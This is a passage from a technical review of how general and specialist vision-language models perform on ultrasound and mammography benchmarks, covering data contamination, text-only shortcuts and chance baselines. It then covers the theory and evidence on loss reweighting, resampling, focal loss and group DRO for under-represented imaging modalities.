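- MedPLIB's training collection includes most of the other source datasets too, yet MedPLIB scored only 4.5 on CT and 5.3 on pathology.
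- Two general models without medical training, GLaMM and OMG-LLaVA, also got their highest scores on ultrasound (38.9 and 34.6).

The third point suggests that the ultrasound questions were easier to guess. If nearly every image shows a breast tumour, a model that tends to answer "breast tumour" will often be right. Retraining MedPLIB without the overlapping images could settle the question, but Chang and colleagues did not do this.

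DrVD-Bench may also overlap with the training data of a model it tests. Many of its reference reports come from PubMedVision, which the developers of HuatuoGPT-Vision built and used to train their model. HuatuoGPT-Vision had the highest overall BERTScore of the 19 models, 90.9.

Private images reduce this risk. RadM-Bench has 360 published teaching cases and 360 unreleased cases from a Chinese hospital. When given images, o3 scored 1.14 out of 3 on the teaching cases and 0.79 on the hospital cases, while the open model InternVL3-78B rose from 0.48 to 0.75, so o3's lead shrank from 0.66 to 0.04. Familiarity with the published cases could explain this, but the two sets also differ in content: 46% of the teaching cases are rare diseases, compared with 9% of the hospital cases. Language is a less likely cause, since o3 did even worse when the researchers translated the Chinese histories into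 English.

### Scores that need no image

A model can also do well without using the image much. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two of them were language models that received only the question text.

One of these text-only models, a version of MedGemma, answered 55.3% of the questions correctly. LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral Small 4 (46.6%) scored lower, although they received the X-rays. The best model that received the X-rays, Gemma 4 26B, scored 68.8%.

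The text-only model did best on a set of 452 questions in which the patient always had the finding. It scored 91.8%, 4.5 points more than Gemma 4, because it nearly always answered "yes". LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question in the whole test. Its accuracy on questions about whether a finding was present was 59.7%, but its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 50%, the same as guessing. The version of LLaVA-Med that Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on CLIMB showed a similar pattern.

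Lotfinia and colleagues then compared the systems on the 1,976 questions that can't be answered reliably without the X-ray. On the questions both models answered, Gemma 4 was 10.4 points ahead of the text-only model in balanced accuracy. This advantage is real but much smaller than one might infer from an accuracy of 68.8%.

They also replaced each X-ray with one from a different patient who had the opposite result for the finding in question. A model that relied fully on the image would change all its correct answers. The three image-and-text models that used the images at all changed only about half of theirs. In a separate test on 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

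The study covers only chest X-rays, so it can't show whether models rely on the text more or less for ultrasound or mammography. RadM-Bench suggests that the problem extends to CT and MRI. On its hospital cases, o3 scored 0.79 with the images and 0.59, about three quarters as much, from the patient's history alone. A model's results on two modalities could therefore differ because the text reveals more of the answer in one set of questions. Comparing text-only scores across modalities would show this and take little effort.

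### Rankings and causes

A test like DrVD-Bench can show which modality a model handles worst on a particular set of questions, which helps a developer decide what to check next, but it can't show why. Seventeen of 19 models did worst on ultrasound, which could be due to a common cause such as too little ultrasound training data. But all 19 answered the same questions, so harder ultrasound tasks would produce the same agreement. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the training data and keep the questions fixed.

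## Tests within ultrasound and within mammography

Tests within one modality avoid comparing CT questions with ultrasound questions. They can also show how a model's performance compares with guessing, a specialist model or a radiologist reading the same images.

### Ultrasound in eight tasks

*U2-BENCH* (Le, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests 23 models on 7,241 ultrasound cases from 40 existing datasets. The cases cover 15 parts of the body, and more than a third show the thyroid or the breast.

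The benchmark has eight tasks. In two, the model classifies the image by disease or severity, or by which standard view it shows. In three, it locates a lesion, an organ, or a landmark from which a doctor would take a measurement. In one, it estimates a measurement, such as the percentage of fat in a liver. In the last two, it writes a report and a short caption.

For the location tasks, Le and colleagues first asked models for the target's coordinates, but many models could not produce valid ones. They then divided each image into nine sectors and asked which one held the target. The table gives accuracy in percent for the five tasks with a fixed set of answers.

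| Task | Random guessing | Median of 23 models | GPT-5 | Dolphin-V1 | Models that beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the disease | 41 | 46 | 54 | 68 | 18 |
| Recognise the view | 32 | 21 | 46 | 69 | 2 |
| Locate the lesion | 11 | 17 | 27 | 48 | 19 |
| Locate the organ | 7 | 9 | 18 | 60 | 19 |
| Locate a landmark | 11 | 10 | 11 | 51 | 6 |

Le and colleagues conclude that models classify ultrasound images fairly well but do poorly on location tasks. Much of that difference comes from the number of possible answers, because random guessing gets 41% of the diagnosis questions right and only 11% of the lesion questions. After correction for chance, the median model scores 0.07 on both tasks. GPT-5 scores 0.21 on diagnosis, 0.17 on lesions, 0.12 on organs and 0 on landmarks. These scores still decline, but much more gently than the raw percentages.

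View recognition is also a classification task, and 21 of the 23 models did worse on it than random guessing. Even on diagnosis, only five models had a higher F1 score than random guessing. Trouble with the answer format can't explain this, because all 17 models checked followed the diagnosis task's instructions at least 94% of the time.

Le and colleagues attribute the weakness on location to noisy images and the lack of large captioned ultrasound collections for training. Both explanations are plausible, but the benchmark can't separate their effects. Missing context is also part of the problem. Gemini 2.0 Pro correctly diagnosed 52.4% of 521 breast and thyroid studies when the prompt named the organ and 45.1% when it did not.

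Larger models were not much better. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL scored 45% on diagnosis with 3 billion parameters and 49% with 72 billion.

Models appear to do worst at report writing, but the low scores may be due to the measure. Le and colleagues scored reports partly by BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a text shares with a reference, so a correct report in different words would score close to zero. No model got more than 7.5 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 1.1, well below the much older LLaVA-1.5 at 6.2, even though GPT-5 was far ahead on diagnosis and views. LLaVA-1.5 probably scored higher because its phrasing was closer to the references, some of which Le and colleagues had translated into English, and not because it described the images better.

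The scores on the measurement task don't show that the models measured anything. All but one of the 23 models had a smaller average error than random numbers, and the best, Qwen-Max, put 69% of its estimates within the allowed margin, against 19% for random numbers. But a program that always answered with a typical value for a healthy adult would also beat random numbers, and the test didn't include that comparison.

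Dolphin-V1 is far ahead on nearly everything. It shares its name with Dolphin AI, which several of the researchers list as an affiliation. Its results suggest that current methods can do much better on these questions than general models do. But the cases come from existing datasets that a developer could also train on, so part of the lead may come from having seen them in training. A test on unpublished images would show how much of the lead does.

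### Stroke risk from carotid ultrasound

*Multimodal Carotid Risk Stratification with Large Vision-Language Models* (Tsolissou, Ganitidis and colleagues, 2025) is a much smaller study that used private ultrasound videos of 72 patients with fatty deposits (plaque) in the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. The researchers tested six open models on five frames from each video and asked what kind of image it was, which part of the body it showed and whether the patient's risk of stroke was high or low.

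Some of the models could not identify the image. In one published example, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna mistook an ultrasound frame of the carotid artery for a mammogram, looked for signs of breast cancer and then rated the stroke risk as low. The 7-billion-parameter version identified the same frame correctly. None of the models classified risk well.

The risk question was partly unfair. Patients counted as high risk if the artery had narrowed by more than 70%, or if they had had a stroke or its warning symptoms in the previous six months. A single frame may show the narrowing, but it can't show the patient's recent history. The groups were also unbalanced, with 59 patients at high risk and 13 at low risk. A model that classified every patient as high risk would be right 82% of the time, so Tsolissou and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which would be 50%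 for that model. With only 13 low-risk patients, classifying one of them differently changes the specificity by almost eight points.

Tsolissou and colleagues got a more useful result by adapting the smaller LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna to their videos with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They split the data by patient, so no one appeared in both the training and test sets. The adapted model classified risk substantially better. Adding the patient's age, medicines and blood results as text raised its specificity and balanced accuracy further, to a level competitive with image networks trained on the same data.

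This is some evidence that a lack of ultrasound training limited the original model, since training on a few dozen patients from one collection was enough to improve it. It's weak evidence about ultrasound in general, because all the videos came from one standardised procedure and the thousands of training frames showed only 72 people.

MedGemma's result on *U2-BENCH* is harder to explain by a shortage of ultrasound data. It came fourth of 23 on the diagnosis task, with 50%, although it had little or no training in diagnosis from ultrasound. Tsolissou and colleagues included it in their study because its documentation listed no ultrasound datasets, while Le and colleagues describe it as covering ultrasound only for writing captions.

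### GPT-5 and the specialist figures for mammography

In March 2026, Florea and colleagues published a test of GPT-5 on four public mammography datasets. They generated multiple-choice questions from each dataset's labels, such as the density grade or the biopsy result. GPT-5 got no examples or extra training. It reasoned step by step and then had to choose one lettered answer.

The questions were also balanced so that each possible answer was correct equally often. Breast density in the EMBED collection has four grades, so guessing would score 25% on average. The older GPT-4o scored 24.3% and GPT-5 scored 56.8%. GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4o at recognising masses (64.5% against 50.0%) and calcifications (63.5% against 44.3%).

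GPT-5 scored 52.8% on whether a finding was malignant, which is about chance if the question had two options. The paper describes the sampling but not the number of questions. The EMBED scores all fall on quarter-points, as they would with 400 questions per task. At that size, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about five points either way.

Florea and colleagues set these results beside figures published for specialist models, and the gaps look enormous.

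| Dataset | GPT-5 on malignancy | Specialist figure | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBED | 52.8% | 82.3% | Mammo-CLIP |
| InBreast | 35.0% | 90.6% | A multi-scale region selection network |
| CMMD | 55.0% | 79.7% | HybMNet |
| CBIS-DDSM | 58.2% | 82.0% | PHYSnet |

The results in the first row come from different images. In *Mammo-CLIP*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) obtained the 82.3% on their own collection of 949 patients and mention EMBED only as an example of a large database. Their test also differed in other ways. The model had all four views of every patient. Of the 479 cancer-free cases, 349 were women whom radiologists had not sent for biopsy, so much of the task was telling confirmed cancers from fairly clear exams.

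Chen and colleagues also used five-fold cross-validation, in which a model is trained on four fifths of the cases and tested on the rest, five times over. In each round they kept the version that scored best on the test portion, which tends to inflate the accuracy. The model still reached an AUC of 0.837 on a second set of 354 women, so it clearly can find cancers. But the difference between 82.3 and 52.8 can't be taken as the gap between GPT-5 and a specialist.

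It isn't clear what the 90.6% for InBreast measures. Florea and colleagues compare it with GPT-5's BI-RADS accuracy (36.9%) in their results, but later list it among figures that mostly concern malignancy. For BI-RADS, 90.6% would be surprisingly high. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports BI-RADS grading on another collection, BMCD, where models trained on mammograms reached a balanced accuracy of 68% to 74%, and models trained on many kinds of medical images reached 43% to 55%. These figures have margins of around ten points either way.

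Florea and colleagues themselves ask for caution, since the specialists were trained and tested under conditions unlike GPT-5's.

### General and specialist models on the same exams

A fair comparison requires testing both kinds of model on the same exams. *MammoSeek* provides a set of 444 screening exams from EMBED, each with all four views. Of these, 111 had cancer, 111 had a benign biopsy and 222 were negative. The AUC measures how well a model separates the cancer exams from the negative ones.

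| Model | Type | AUC on EMBED | AUC on VinDr-Mammo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | General, medical | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | General | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| NYU BI-RADS classifier | Specialist | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Mammo-CLIP | Specialist | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| NYU cancer classifier | Specialist | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The Mammo-CLIP in this table is not the model that Florea and colleagues cite. Two research groups gave the same name to different models.

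On identical exams, the two good specialists scored at least 0.16 higher in AUC than the best general model. The NYU BI-RADS classifier is also a specialist, but it did no better than the general Qwen3-VL-32B. It was trained on mammograms to predict the radiologist's category, and specializing in mammography doesn't help much if the model learned the wrong target for the test.

The gap also shrinks when the models decide which women to call back. On EMBED, Qwen3-VL-32B flagged 36% of the breasts with cancer and cleared 89% of the others, while the NYU cancer classifier flagged 45% and cleared 90%. The two smaller general models were not useful for this task, because Lingshu graded every breast BI-RADS 4 and Qwen2.5-VL flagged only 6% of the cancers.

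These general models are open and have 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the result is not direct evidence about GPT-5 or the stronger commercial models that followed it. The obvious next test would be to run those models on the same 444 exams.

### Four commercial models and three radiologists

*From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (September 2026) tested four commercial models that were new at the start of that year: ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark. Three radiologists with five to nine years of mammography experience read the same images, which came from a public dataset and showed both standard views of 215 breasts from 179 women.

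All the readers graded density, gave a BI-RADS category from 1 to 5, decided whether the breast needed a biopsy, and estimated the probability of cancer. The reference for the first three tasks was the judgment of two other radiologists, and for cancer it was the tissue result or long follow-up. The models read every case twice, once with the plain images and once with a hand-drawn outline around the lesion. The radiologists got only the plain images.

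The table shows the range across the readers in each group. The second column is the majority-class baseline, the score of a program that always gives the most common answer.

| Task | Always the commonest answer | Models, plain images | Models, with outline | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density, four grades | 54% | 51–57% | 51–57% | 37–68% |
| BI-RADS, five categories | 35% | 35–41% | 31–45% | 57–67% |
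| Biopsy or not | 61% | 64–71% | 61–75% | 85–90% |
| Cancer probability (AUC) | 0.50 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.76–0.87 | 0.81–0.88 |

With plain images, ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini did exactly as well on BI-RADS as a program that always answers "4". The models did slightly better on the biopsy question, but every radiologist did significantly better than every model. When given the outline, Gemini recommended a biopsy for 214 of the 215 breasts.

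Density was different because the radiologists disagreed widely about it. One matched the reference on only 37% of breasts and placed 60 in the fattiest grade, compared with three in the reference. Given that disagreement, a model's score of 57% looks less bad, though it is still only three points above the baseline.

The models came closest to the radiologists on the cancer estimates. With lesion outlines, Sonnet 4.6 reached an AUC of 0.87 and Muse Spark 0.83, and neither was significantly different from the radiologists. But somebody had to find each lesion before outlining it, so this compares radiologists who search the breast and judge what they find with models that only judge. Without outlines, no model scored above 0.73, while every radiologist scored at least 0.80.

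The same women had also had contrast-enhanced mammography, in which an injected iodine dye highlights areas with a rich blood supply. Adding those images raised the AUCs of models without outlines to between 0.72 and 0.83, and the radiologists' AUCs to between 0.89 and 0.94. It made no significant difference for models that already had the outlines. The outlines and the dye both help the model locate the lesion, which suggests that much of these models' difficulty with ordinary mammograms is in finding it.

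Other tests would probably give different numbers. The study used compressed JPEG files, which may have lost fine calcifications. Each model answered each case only once, and the models may have been trained on the dataset, which is public. The study also lists earlier results for GPT-4o on BI-RADS grading, which range from 9.6% to 66.2%. A single accuracy figure for a general model on mammograms is therefore of little use without details of the test that produced it.

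### The majority-class baseline

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, from November 2026, used far more images. It tested four open models, MedGemma, Lingshu, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received 5,106 BI-RADS questions and 5,821 density questions from a screening collection of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), and 14,303 BI-RADS questions from EMBED.

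Always answering with the most common BI-RADS category would score 59.4% on the RSNA questions and 62.1% on the EMBED questions. MedGemma came closest to this baseline, with 42.4% and 36.7%. Lingshu scored 12.0% and 10.3%.

The baseline is a harsh standard because always choosing the most common category requires information the models did not have, namely which category is most common. A model can use the image well and still score below the baseline if it reports too many suspicious findings in a mostly healthy population. MedGemma's score below 59.4% therefore does not prove that it ignored the mammograms.

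The researchers also added a "none of the above" option to every question, then replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph, a blank image or nothing. MedGemma still assigned a BI-RADS category every time, with a stated confidence of about 95 out of 100. Lingshu assigned one in about four in five of these cases. InternVL3 did much better, choosing "none of the above" for 14% of real mammograms and 91% of the cases without a mammogram. Qwen2-VL also chose it for most of the cases without a mammogram, but it had done so for 63% of the real mammograms too.

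Another test used the same mammograms but shuffled the answer options and added a few meaningless ones. Between 40% and 99% of the answers changed, depending on the model and the task. MedGemma's BI-RADS accuracy fell by 24.8 points to about 18%, roughly what guessing among six categories would give. Its lead over the other models had depended largely on the order of the options.

Explanations didn't help much. In one case, InternVL3 correctly chose BI-RADS 0, which calls for more images, but described the breast as normal. MedGemma also described it as normal, chose the matching category, BI-RADS 1, and was marked wrong.

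GPT-5 scored 56.8% on balanced density questions, where always giving the same answer would score 25%. ChatGPT-5.2 scored 55.8% on plain images in the September study, where the baseline from always giving the same answer was 54%. Although the scores are similar, only GPT-5's is good evidence that the model can grade density, because it is well above its baseline.

### Missing views, earlier exams, video and normal cases

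The models did not receive women's earlier exams in any of these mammography tests. The radiologists in the September study didn't have them either, so they may have scored lower than they would in daily work.

The tests also differ in how many views they include. RSNA questions have a single image, the September study used two views of each breast, and only *MammoSeek* used full four-view exams throughout. Chen and colleagues' specialist model was 76% accurate with only the views of both breasts from above, 79% with only the angled views, and 82% with all four. That gain is useful, but too small to explain why a general model performs close to chance.

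The ultrasound tests leave out movement. Le and colleagues reduced each video to a few frames, and Tsolissou and colleagues tested their models on single frames even though they had the full videos. Neither study compared frames with video, so the effect on performance is unknown.

The mix of cases in these tests is far from that of a screening clinic. Chen and colleagues cite a rate of about 3.6 cancers per 1,000 screening exams. Cancer was present in a quarter of the exams in *MammoSeek* and in half of the 949 patients used for Mammo-CLIP. In the September study, 61% of the breasts called for a biopsy.

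Researchers enrich their tests with cancers because a few hundred ordinary exams would contain only one or two. But a false-alarm rate that looks tolerable in such a test can be far too high for a clinic. With plain images, Muse Spark cleared half of the breasts that needed no biopsy. At that rate, about 500 of every 1,000 healthy women would get an unnecessary biopsy recommendation. The true number would probably be lower, since only 15 of the 215 breasts in the study were plainly normal (BI-RADS 1) and 51 were in category 3, "probably benign", where even radiologists hesitate. A test made up mostly of suspicious breasts can't show how a model would handle the normal ones that make up most of screening.

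## What reweighting can do in theory

Developers who can't get more mammograms can give the ones they have more weight in training. Whether this helps depends on why the model performs poorly on mammograms.

Training changes a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are on the training examples. Suppose the N examples come from K domains, here the imaging modalities. If domain d has n_d examples with an average loss of L_d, the total loss is

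L = (n₁/N) L₁ + (n₂/N) L₂ + … + (n_K/N) L_K

Each update moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The gradient is a sum of the domains' gradients, with the same weights as in the loss. A domain's influence on each update is therefore its share of the examples multiplied by the size of its gradient.

In CLIMB's counts for seven modalities, CT makes up 73% of 2.49 million samples, mammography 1% and ultrasound 0.07%. With random batches of 64, an ultrasound sample would appear about once in 24 batches. Ultrasound gradients may well be larger than CT gradients while the model still reads ultrasound badly, but they would have to be about 1,100 times larger for ultrasound to influence training as much as CT.

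### Weights, resampling, focal loss and group DRO

Loss weighting multiplies the loss ℓ_i of each example by a number that depends on its domain:

L_w = (1/N) Σ w_d(i) ℓ_i

The traditional choice is inverse frequency, w_d = N / (K n_d), which gives every domain the same total weight. With CLIMB's counts, a CT slice gets a weight of 0.2, a mammogram 14 and an ultrasound sample 218, so one ultrasound sample counts as much as about 1,100 CT slices.

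That figure depends on how Dai and colleagues counted. Adding CLIMB's 10,247 heart videos to the ultrasound total cuts the figure to about 150. If the large lung-clot collection also counts as 12,195 volumes instead of 1.8 million slices, an ultrasound sample gets only about three times the weight of a CT sample.

Many developers use softer weights, such as the inverse square root of the frequency. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) is based on the idea that new examples increasingly repeat old ones. It replaces n, the number of examples in a class, with (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β), where β is a constant just below 1, and weights the class by the inverse of the result. This suits CT well, since neighbouring slices of one chest look almost the same.

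| Weighting | Ultrasound sample relative to CT slice | Ultrasound's share of total weight | Mammography's share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.07% | 1.0% | 2,490,000 |
| Effective number, β = 0.9999 | 7 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2,440,000 |
| Inverse square root | 33 | 1.5% | 5.8% | 1,060,000 |
| Inverse frequency | 1,109 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 60,000 |

(The last column is explained below.) These formulas don't show which row is right. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) criticizes the whole field for this, arguing that existing schemes don't specify what the losses should look like after reweighting.

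Resampling changes how often the model trains on an example and leaves its loss alone. The developer picks a share q_d for each domain, and the chance of drawing a particular example from it is

P(i) = q_d / n_d

Drawing equal shares from each domain gives the same average gradient as inverse-frequency weights. Over 2.49 million draws from CLIMB, the model would train on each ultrasound sample 218 times and never on most CT slices. The alternative, cutting every domain down to the size of the smallest, would discard 99.5% of the data.

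Focal loss looks at how well the model already does on an example, and not at where the example came from. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for software that checks up to 100,000 locations in a photograph, nearly all of them empty background. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, the loss is

FL = −(1 − p)^γ log p

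"Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" introduced a loss function that gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well. It was designed for images that are mostly background. With the focusing parameter γ set to 2, an example counts one-hundredth as much as under ordinary cross-entropy loss if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and at least a quarter as much if that probability is 0.5 or below. Mammograms are mostly normal tissue, so the same approach applies to them.

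Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss:

minimise max(L₁, L₂, …, L_K)

In practice, group DRO keeps a weight q_d for each group, multiplies it by exp(η L_d) at each step and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With η = 0.1, the weight of a group with a loss of 2.0 grows by about 16% per step relative to that of a group with a loss of 0.5, or about 4.5 times over ten steps. This is a risk in mammography because radiologists disagree about BI-RADS categories. The loss on those labels can't fall to zero, so group DRO may keep adding weight to a domain where the model has nothing left to learn.

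DRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind QoQ-Med, applies a related idea to rewards, scaling them by domain and by difficulty.

### Variance and memorising

In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) showed that reweighting and resampling give the same gradient on average but different noise. If the data contain only CT and ultrasound, and each counts for half, ultrasound contributes 0.5 times its squared gradient to the variance of a single-example update under resampling, and 277 times under reweighting. With reweighting, nearly all updates contain no ultrasound, and the rare one that does changes the model by a large amount.

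An and colleagues illustrated this with a one-parameter model and two groups. The groups should have counted 40% and 60%, but they made up 90% and 10% of the data. The weighted run started close to the right solution but jumped to the wrong one within a few steps, while the resampled run stayed near the right one. By their formulas, when the groups should count about equally, the largest stable learning rate is 2 with resampling and 4/(1 + r) with weights, where r is the ratio of the group sizes in the data. At CLIMB's ratio of CT to ultrasound, the limit with weights is 0.0036. Optimisers that adapt their step sizes may handle extreme weights better, but the example explains why such weights often force developers to train very slowly.

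The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

*Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) explains effective sample size as the number of units that a weighted regression meaningfully uses. If all weights are equal, it is the number of examples. With inverse-frequency weights, CLIMB's 2.49 million samples have an effective sample size of about 60,000, or 2.4% of the total. Raising the ultrasound weight further would bring this down towards 1,633, the number of ultrasound samples, because it approaches the number of heavily weighted examples once they dominate, as *MDRefine* (2024) works out for molecular simulations.

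The formula is only a rough guide here. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for correcting survey samples, notes that the underlying calculation assumes weights and outcomes are uncorrelated, and weights set by modality surely break that assumption. But because all ultrasound samples get the same weight, the effective sample size within ultrasound is exactly 1,633 whether that weight is 1 or 1,000.

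That is why heavy weights can lead to memorising. A model trained with heavy weights on the same 1,633 samples can learn their particular features, such as a scanner's text overlay, instead of what a tumour looks like. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured the effect on bird photographs. After group DRO training, accuracy was 1.0 percentage point lower on new images than on training images for the largest group, and 15.4 points lower for the smallest group, which had 56 training images.

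### Problems that weights can correct

Weights help most when the model can't fit all of its training data. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. The line can't pass through every point, and the weights determine where its errors fall. A small image network that must read CT and mammograms with the same limited set of features is in a similar position, and without weights it will mostly learn features for CT.

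Reweighting can help when a network has enough capacity to learn every class but not enough training time. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but couldn't separate the two rare ones until step 183. With weights, it had learned all four about evenly by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, rare classes take longer to learn by a factor of about the square root of the imbalance, and inverse-square-root weights remove this difference. The weights change how quickly the classes are learned, but training eventually reaches the same end state with or without them.

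This matters because developers of large general models usually stop training when the budget runs out or the average score levels off, before the model has learned everything it can from each modality. If CT makes up 73% of the average, the average can level off long before the mammography score does.

Weights can also move a model's operating point, the balance between missed cancers and false alarms. If each cancer counts w times as much as each normal image, the best policy is to flag an image whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 1/(1 + w). With w = 19, that threshold is 5%, compared with 50% when both count equally. Two specialist classifiers in the MammoSeek tests had a poorly placed operating point. They ranked exams well but missed most of the suspicious breasts in one dataset.

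Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved for linear models that when the classes overlap and no boundary can separate them, the weights shift the boundary towards one side or the other. Shifting the boundary between cancers and normal exams requires weighting cancers rather than all mammograms, because a weight for the whole modality multiplies both alike. A developer can get much the same result by changing the threshold after training, which takes far less computation.

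### Problems that weights can't correct

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, but it can't make up for examples that are missing. CLIMB's four ultrasound collections cover the heart, the breast and lungs with COVID-19, so no weighting of them will teach a model about thyroid nodules. The same is true of a scanner brand or patient group that the collections lack. This limit is part of the theory, because importance weights are only defined where the training data and the target population overlap. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, make the same distinction between a changed mix of familiar groups, which weights are meant to handle, and environments that are new to the model.

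Weights also multiply the effect of labeling errors, like those that kept the mammography collection CMMD out of CLIMB's experiments. Under inverse-frequency weights, a wrong label on a mammogram would count as much as 73 wrong labels on CT slices. Focal loss makes the problem worse because it gives more weight to hard examples, and a correct answer that contradicts a wrong label looks like one. Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of outliers.

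Reweighting cannot restore detail that the software removed when it shrank the image. If calcifications are no longer visible in the input, a higher penalty for missing them can only push the model to predict "cancer" more often.

Some evidence from medical images is also discouraging, though it concerns groups of patients, not modalities. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 pretrained models on 17 datasets, including X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound, for performance gaps between groups such as men and women. The existing remedies it covered, which included group rebalancing, were not very effective when developers fine-tuned only a small part of the model.

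### Large networks that fit their training data

Byrd and Lipton posed the most serious challenge to loss weighting. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect was gone. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the answer, compared with 78% agreement between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

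They found the same with a language model that classified whether two sentences had the same meaning. When they made one class scarce and used weights to compensate, the weights did not restore the balance, whereas removing examples of a class did change the predictions. An L2 penalty, which keeps parameters small, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

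The margin m measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary, and for large margins the standard cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives e^(−(m − ln w)), so a weight of 1,100 has the same effect as subtracting about 7 from the margin. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing its loss by increasing all the margins, and a difference of 7 eventually becomes negligible. Xu and colleagues proved that for linear models on separable data, the weights affect how fast training approaches the final boundary but do not change the boundary itself.

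Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replied in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that the loss function causes the problem, not the size of the network. They used a loss that falls like 1/m, where m is the margin. A weight of 1,100 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 1,100, and this effect doesn't fade as training continues. On images with scarce classes or misleading correlations, their weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Their theory is less practical because its recommended weights are near the cube of the imbalance, which would be over a billion at CLIMB's ratio of CT to ultrasound.

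Zhai and colleagues extended the negative result to weights that change during training, including group DRO. They considered linear models with more parameters than examples, and very wide networks. Whatever the weights, each update adds a combination of the training examples to the parameters, and only one such combination fits all the examples exactly. So every scheme that fits the data produces the same model. A penalty on large parameters changes this only if it is strong enough to make the model noticeably worse on its training data.

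Sagawa and colleagues had already seen both outcomes in experiments. Ordinary training got at least 99.9% of the training examples right in every group, so there was no poorly fitted group for group DRO to improve. On new examples, accuracy on the worst group of a celebrity-photo dataset was 41.1% with either method. They then used stronger penalties and stopped training early, choosing the settings that did best for the worst group. This table gives the accuracy on that group, in percent.

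| Task | Smallest group in training | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Hair colour in celebrity photos | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

These are big gains, and group DRO lowered average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. But the models had been pretrained on large general datasets and already had the features needed to recognise a bird. It isn't clear that a model with hardly any mammograms in its pretraining has the features to recognise a cancer.

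Later work hasn't settled whether weighting or resampling is better. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) summarises some experiments in which removing examples from the majority group worked in large networks but giving the minority more weight failed, and others in which both methods were competitive on common benchmarks. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that accuracy on the worst-performing group could collapse during training with either extra weight or repeated examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) concludes that weighting beats removing majority examples when a developer retrains only a network's last layer. It finds that this advantage grows with the ratio of parameters to data, because discarding data raises that ratio further.

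Giving mammograms more weight may help a medical model that still gets its training mammograms wrong, because it is underfitting that modality. If the model gets them right but fails on new mammograms, more weight on the same images will achieve little without stronger regularisation, and may well make things worse. Comparing the training and test scores for each modality is an easy way to tell which problem a model has. One model can have both at once, because it may memorise 1,633 ultrasound samples long before it has fitted 1.8 million CT slices.

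### Sampling by transfer between domains

All these methods treat domains as competing for a fixed amount of training, although training on one domain can also improve performance on another. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this transfer to decide which domain to train on next. They tested their method on text, with reinforcement learning in six domains: mathematics, programming, logic, simulation, tables and science.

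The program scores each domain on two signals. The first is how much the model's answers to the same question vary in quality, which this kind of reinforcement learning depends on. The second, which gets 80% of the weight, is whether the domain's gradient points the same way as the gradients from the other domains. If it does, a training step that helps one domain should help the others too. The program samples high-scoring domains more often, updates the scores during training, and occasionally returns to domains it has neglected.

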